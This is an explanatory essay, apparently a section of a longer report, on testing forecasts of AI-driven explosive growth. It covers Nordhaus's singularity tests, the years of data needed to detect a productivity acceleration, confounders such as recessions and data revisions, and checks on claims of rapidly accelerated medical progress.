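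The weak-links argument is persuasive for the next decade or so, which is about the period Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies it to. The argument gets weaker over longer periods because it depends on there being tasks that machines still can't do. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 if AI can eventually do every task. Bayesian Investor accepts much of their approach but expects AI to automate the last tasks sooner. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the date of full automation, which we can't work out from past growth rates.

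### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for possible warning signs of an explosion in economic growth. He defines the "singularity" as a date when growth passes 20% a year. The paper revises a 2015 draft, and he published the final version in 2021.

His model has two inputs, labour, which grows slowly, and information capital such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. The growth of output is approximately

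growth = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is capital's share of income and effective capital takes account of quality. Everything depends on what happens to α as computers get cheaper.

Suppose computers become 10% cheaper each year relative to everything else. If σ is 1.25, buyers use enough extra computing that its share of spending rises by about 2.5% a year, so a share of 2% grows to 2.6% after a decade. If σ is 0.5, the share shrinks by about 5% a year, to 1.2%. The fastest-improving input therefore gains weight in the formula when σ is above 1, and growth speeds up. When σ is below 1, it loses weight, and even very fast progress in computing eventually has little effect on growth. With labour constant, capital improving by 10% a year and a σ of 1.25, Nordhaus's simulated economy explodes after about 70 years.

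Before testing production, Nordhaus checked whether consumers shift their spending towards the goods that get cheaper fastest. In US data on up to 90 kinds of goods and services since 1929, they mostly did the opposite. He estimates that this slowed growth by about 0.1 points a year. He then looked for six signs on the production side:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
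|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (σ above 1) | 1.08 or 0.66 for 1948–2014, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell in every period since 1960 | Negative |
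| Information capital takes a rising share of all capital | 4.6% in 1960 and 10.1% in 2012 | Positive |
| Productivity accelerates in industries that use computers | No general acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |

The first sign matters most in his model and is the hardest to measure. The estimate of 1.08 assumes that technology improved capital and labour equally, while the estimate of 0.66 allows it to have improved one more than the other. The same data can therefore give an estimate above or below the critical value of 1, depending on that assumption.

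The last sign is faster measured productivity growth in industries that use computers, such as airlines and banks. If official statistics underestimate how much computers improve, these industries will seem to produce more without using more inputs. Nordhaus found no such acceleration. The statistics could still miss progress in gadgets that consumers buy directly, but he dismisses this because they make up only about 2.5% of the economy. He says that even an error of 10% a year in their productivity would hide just 0.025 percentage points of overall growth. Multiplying his own figures gives 0.25 points, a quarter of the TFP growth he measured. Growth would then be higher than it looks, but the error would hide an acceleration only if it had increased over time.

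### Extrapolating to a date

Nordhaus used the two positive signs to estimate when the singularity would arrive. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. He extended the share's rise since 2000 in a straight line and projected that it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years.

Newer data put that date later. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's share in private business was 35% in 1950, 33% in both 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. If the share kept rising at its post-2000 rate of 0.39 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2120. At its average rate since 1950, it would get there in about 2420.

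The share of information capital is even more sensitive to the method:

| How the share grows after 2012 | Date it reaches 80% |
|---|---|
| By the same percentage each year as in 1960–2012 | About 2150 |
| Along a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% | About 2230 |
| By the same number of points each year | About 2670 |

Nordhaus extrapolated the share at its historical growth rate and concluded that the singularity was more than a century away by this measure. The logistic curve makes more sense because a share can't exceed 100%. But none of these dates is a good forecast, because they were all calculated as if AI won't change the trend, and the point of the test is to find out whether it will. It's more useful to check whether the two series start to rise faster than before.

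### Why the signs may come late

An economy on its way to explosive growth could fail most of Nordhaus's tests for decades. Jones and Tonetti simulate three futures that follow the past pattern of automation. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need people and growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year. In the third, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth rates in all three look the same for the next 75 years.

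Capital's share can also be misleading, because in the last of these futures it stays at around 36% while growth speeds up. An observer who waited for it to reach 80% would miss the acceleration. Tasks are also hard to substitute for one another in all three futures (σ is 0.3), yet growth explodes in one of them. This can't happen in Nordhaus's model because σ is fixed, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model, machines gradually learn to do more tasks. A low σ is therefore little help in predicting what happens once machines can do every task.

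This makes negative results much less reassuring. Suppose we give explosive growth within 50 years a 30% chance, and the tests have a false-positive rate of 5%. If the tests would already detect 80% of approaching explosions, finding nothing lowers the probability to 8%. If they would detect only 20%, it falls only to 27%. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that no explosion was under way by 2015, but weak evidence about whether one will be under way by 2060.

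Signs that appear late are less of a problem for forecasts of fast change. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, growth starts at 4.2% a year in the 2020s, so a few years of growth data should be enough to test it, without waiting for capital's share of income to change.

### How many years a productivity test needs

How many years depends on the size of the rise and on how much growth normally varies. If we know the old average growth rate, the number of years needed after the change is

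n = (2.49 × s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation of yearly growth and d is the rise to detect. The 2.49 is the sum of 1.64, for a one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate, and 0.84, for a power of 80%. With an s of 1.5 points and a d of 1 point, n is 3.73², or about 14 years. (The 31 years given for a noisier economy at the start came from a two-sided test, which also looks for slowdowns.)

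The standard deviation varies between series and periods, so an economist should calculate it from the chosen baseline years. The table shows how much it matters:

| Rise in yearly growth | s = 1 point | s = 1.5 points | s = 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 618 years | 1,391 years | 2,473 years |
| 0.7 points | 13 years | 29 years | 51 years |
| 1 point | 7 years | 14 years | 25 years |
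| 3 points | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 10 points | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

National productivity data will never confirm Acemoglu's forecast, because an effect of less than 0.1 points can't be distinguished from zero. The data also can't settle his disagreement with Aghion and Bunel within the decade that both forecasts cover, because distinguishing 0.1 points from 0.7 would take 39 years with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Economists have to test forecasts of such small effects with data on particular tasks and companies. A rise of 10 points is almost seven standard deviations and would stand out in a single year. The fast scenario's 4.2% is 2.2 points above the trend, a difference that would take about three years to detect.

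These times assume that we know the baseline exactly. If we estimate it from the previous 70 years, detecting a rise of 1 point with an s of 1.5 takes 18 years instead of 14. If we estimate it from the previous 20 years, detection takes 46 years. With 13 years or less of earlier data, the test never reaches 80% power because the baseline remains too uncertain.

Good and bad years also tend to come in runs. If 30% of each year's departure from the average carries over into the next year, the test takes 26 years instead of 14.

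### Recessions, investment booms and revised data

Recovery from a recession can be mistaken for a break in the productivity trend. When demand returns, companies often produce more with their existing staff, so productivity grows unusually fast for a year or two. If growth is 2 percentage points above trend in each of the first two years of a recovery, a five-year average starting with those years will be 0.8 points too high. Economists can reduce this error by comparing whole business cycles, from one peak to the next.

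An investment boom is harder to deal with because AI may have caused it. Output per hour can grow because technology improves or because workers have more capital, such as equipment. Capital's contribution is roughly its share of income times the growth in capital per hour. If that share is 42%, raising the growth of capital per hour by 2.4 percentage points a year adds about 1 point to annual productivity growth. Companies could achieve that by building data centres, even if the AI in them helped nobody work better. The extra growth would end when investment levelled off relative to the size of the economy.

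TFP removes the effect of extra equipment, so a forecast about AI's usefulness should use it. However, companies that reorganise their work around AI may spend years on training and new procedures, and the statistics include that spending but not the know-how it builds. Measured TFP can therefore be too low at first and too high later, once the know-how starts to raise output.

Statistical agencies also revise their figures. Independent errors in separate years mostly average out, but a revision can move several recent years in the same direction, as when an agency gets better data on software investment. If such a revision cuts a measured acceleration from 1 point to 0.5, the time needed to detect it rises from 14 years to 56. Evidence for a slowdown in Canada appeared and then disappeared partly because of revisions like this. A forecaster should therefore state in advance which edition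 of the data will decide the result, as in the worked ECI forecast.

### A century of medical progress in a decade

In 2024 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, forecast that AI could bring as much as a century of biological progress in five to ten years, possibly including a doubling of the human lifespan. A century of progress and a doubled lifespan imply very different gains.

The table starts from the 2019 record for national life expectancy, about 87, and compares the forecast with the record's pace in 1840–2000 (0.24 years per year) and in 2009–2019 (0.15). The last column uses the earlier rule that halving adult death rates adds about eight years:

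| Forecast for the next ten years | Total gain | Gain per year | Yearly fall in death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace continues | 1.5 years | 0.15 years | 1.3% |
| A century of progress at the recent pace | 15 years | 1.5 years | 12% |
| A century of progress at the 1840–2000 pace | 24 years | 2.4 years | 19% |
| Life expectancy doubles | 87 years | 8.7 years | 53% |

If the progress took five years instead of ten, the gains per year would be twice as large. Doubling life expectancy would take about 360 years of progress at the faster historical pace, or 580 at the recent pace. Death rates would also have to fall almost 2,000-fold, which medicine alone couldn't achieve because people would still die in accidents.

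A defender could reply that biological progress need not raise life expectancy steadily, since a treatment that slowed ageing itself might raise it more than a century of work on separate diseases. That is possible, but the doubling would then depend on one specific breakthrough, and ten times as much ordinary progress wouldn't be enough.

The forecaster also has to define lifespan. Life expectancy is calculated from a single year's death rates, so it could in principle double within a decade, but actual lifespans take much longer to observe. Someone who is 115 today won't turn 150 until 2061. The forecaster also has to say when the five to ten years start.

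### Earlier signs of faster medical progress

Drug trials can provide evidence sooner than death rates. Suppose that 30% of drugs normally succeed in mid-stage trials, which check whether a drug works in a small group of patients, and that AI raises this to 50%. A one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power would need about 35 completed trials to detect the increase. If AI raised the success rate only to 35%, the test would need more than 500. Companies could also raise their success rate by choosing easier diseases, so the test should compare drugs for similar conditions.

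Drug approvals come later but are easier to count. If a regulator approves 50 new drugs a year on average and that average rises to 60, detecting the change takes just over three years, or longer if approvals vary more than chance alone would produce. A tenfold rise would be obvious within months. But approvals also rise when the regulator relaxes its rules, and ten similar drugs for one disease may do less good than a single new type of treatment.

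The time from a drug's first human trial to its approval may be the most informative measure for testing a forecast that AI will compress a century of medical progress into a decade. Suppose this takes eight years and researchers need the results before they can design the next generation of treatments. A century then has room for about 12 generations, and each would have to take less than ten months to fit them all into a decade. AI can test many ideas at once, which helps when they don't depend on one another, but learning whether a treatment prevents deaths over eight years still takes eight years. If the time to approval stays near its old level, better drugs in a single generation could still bring large gains, but a century of step-by-step progress could not happen in a decade.

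Death rates among older people are the most direct test, and they would show a large effect quickly once treatments were in wide use. They have recently fallen by just over 1% a year, while even the mildest version of the forecast requires a fall of 12% a year. One year with a fall that large wouldn't be enough evidence, because death rates also drop sharply after an epidemic. Two or three such years in a row, across several countries and causes of death, would be very hard to explain any other way.
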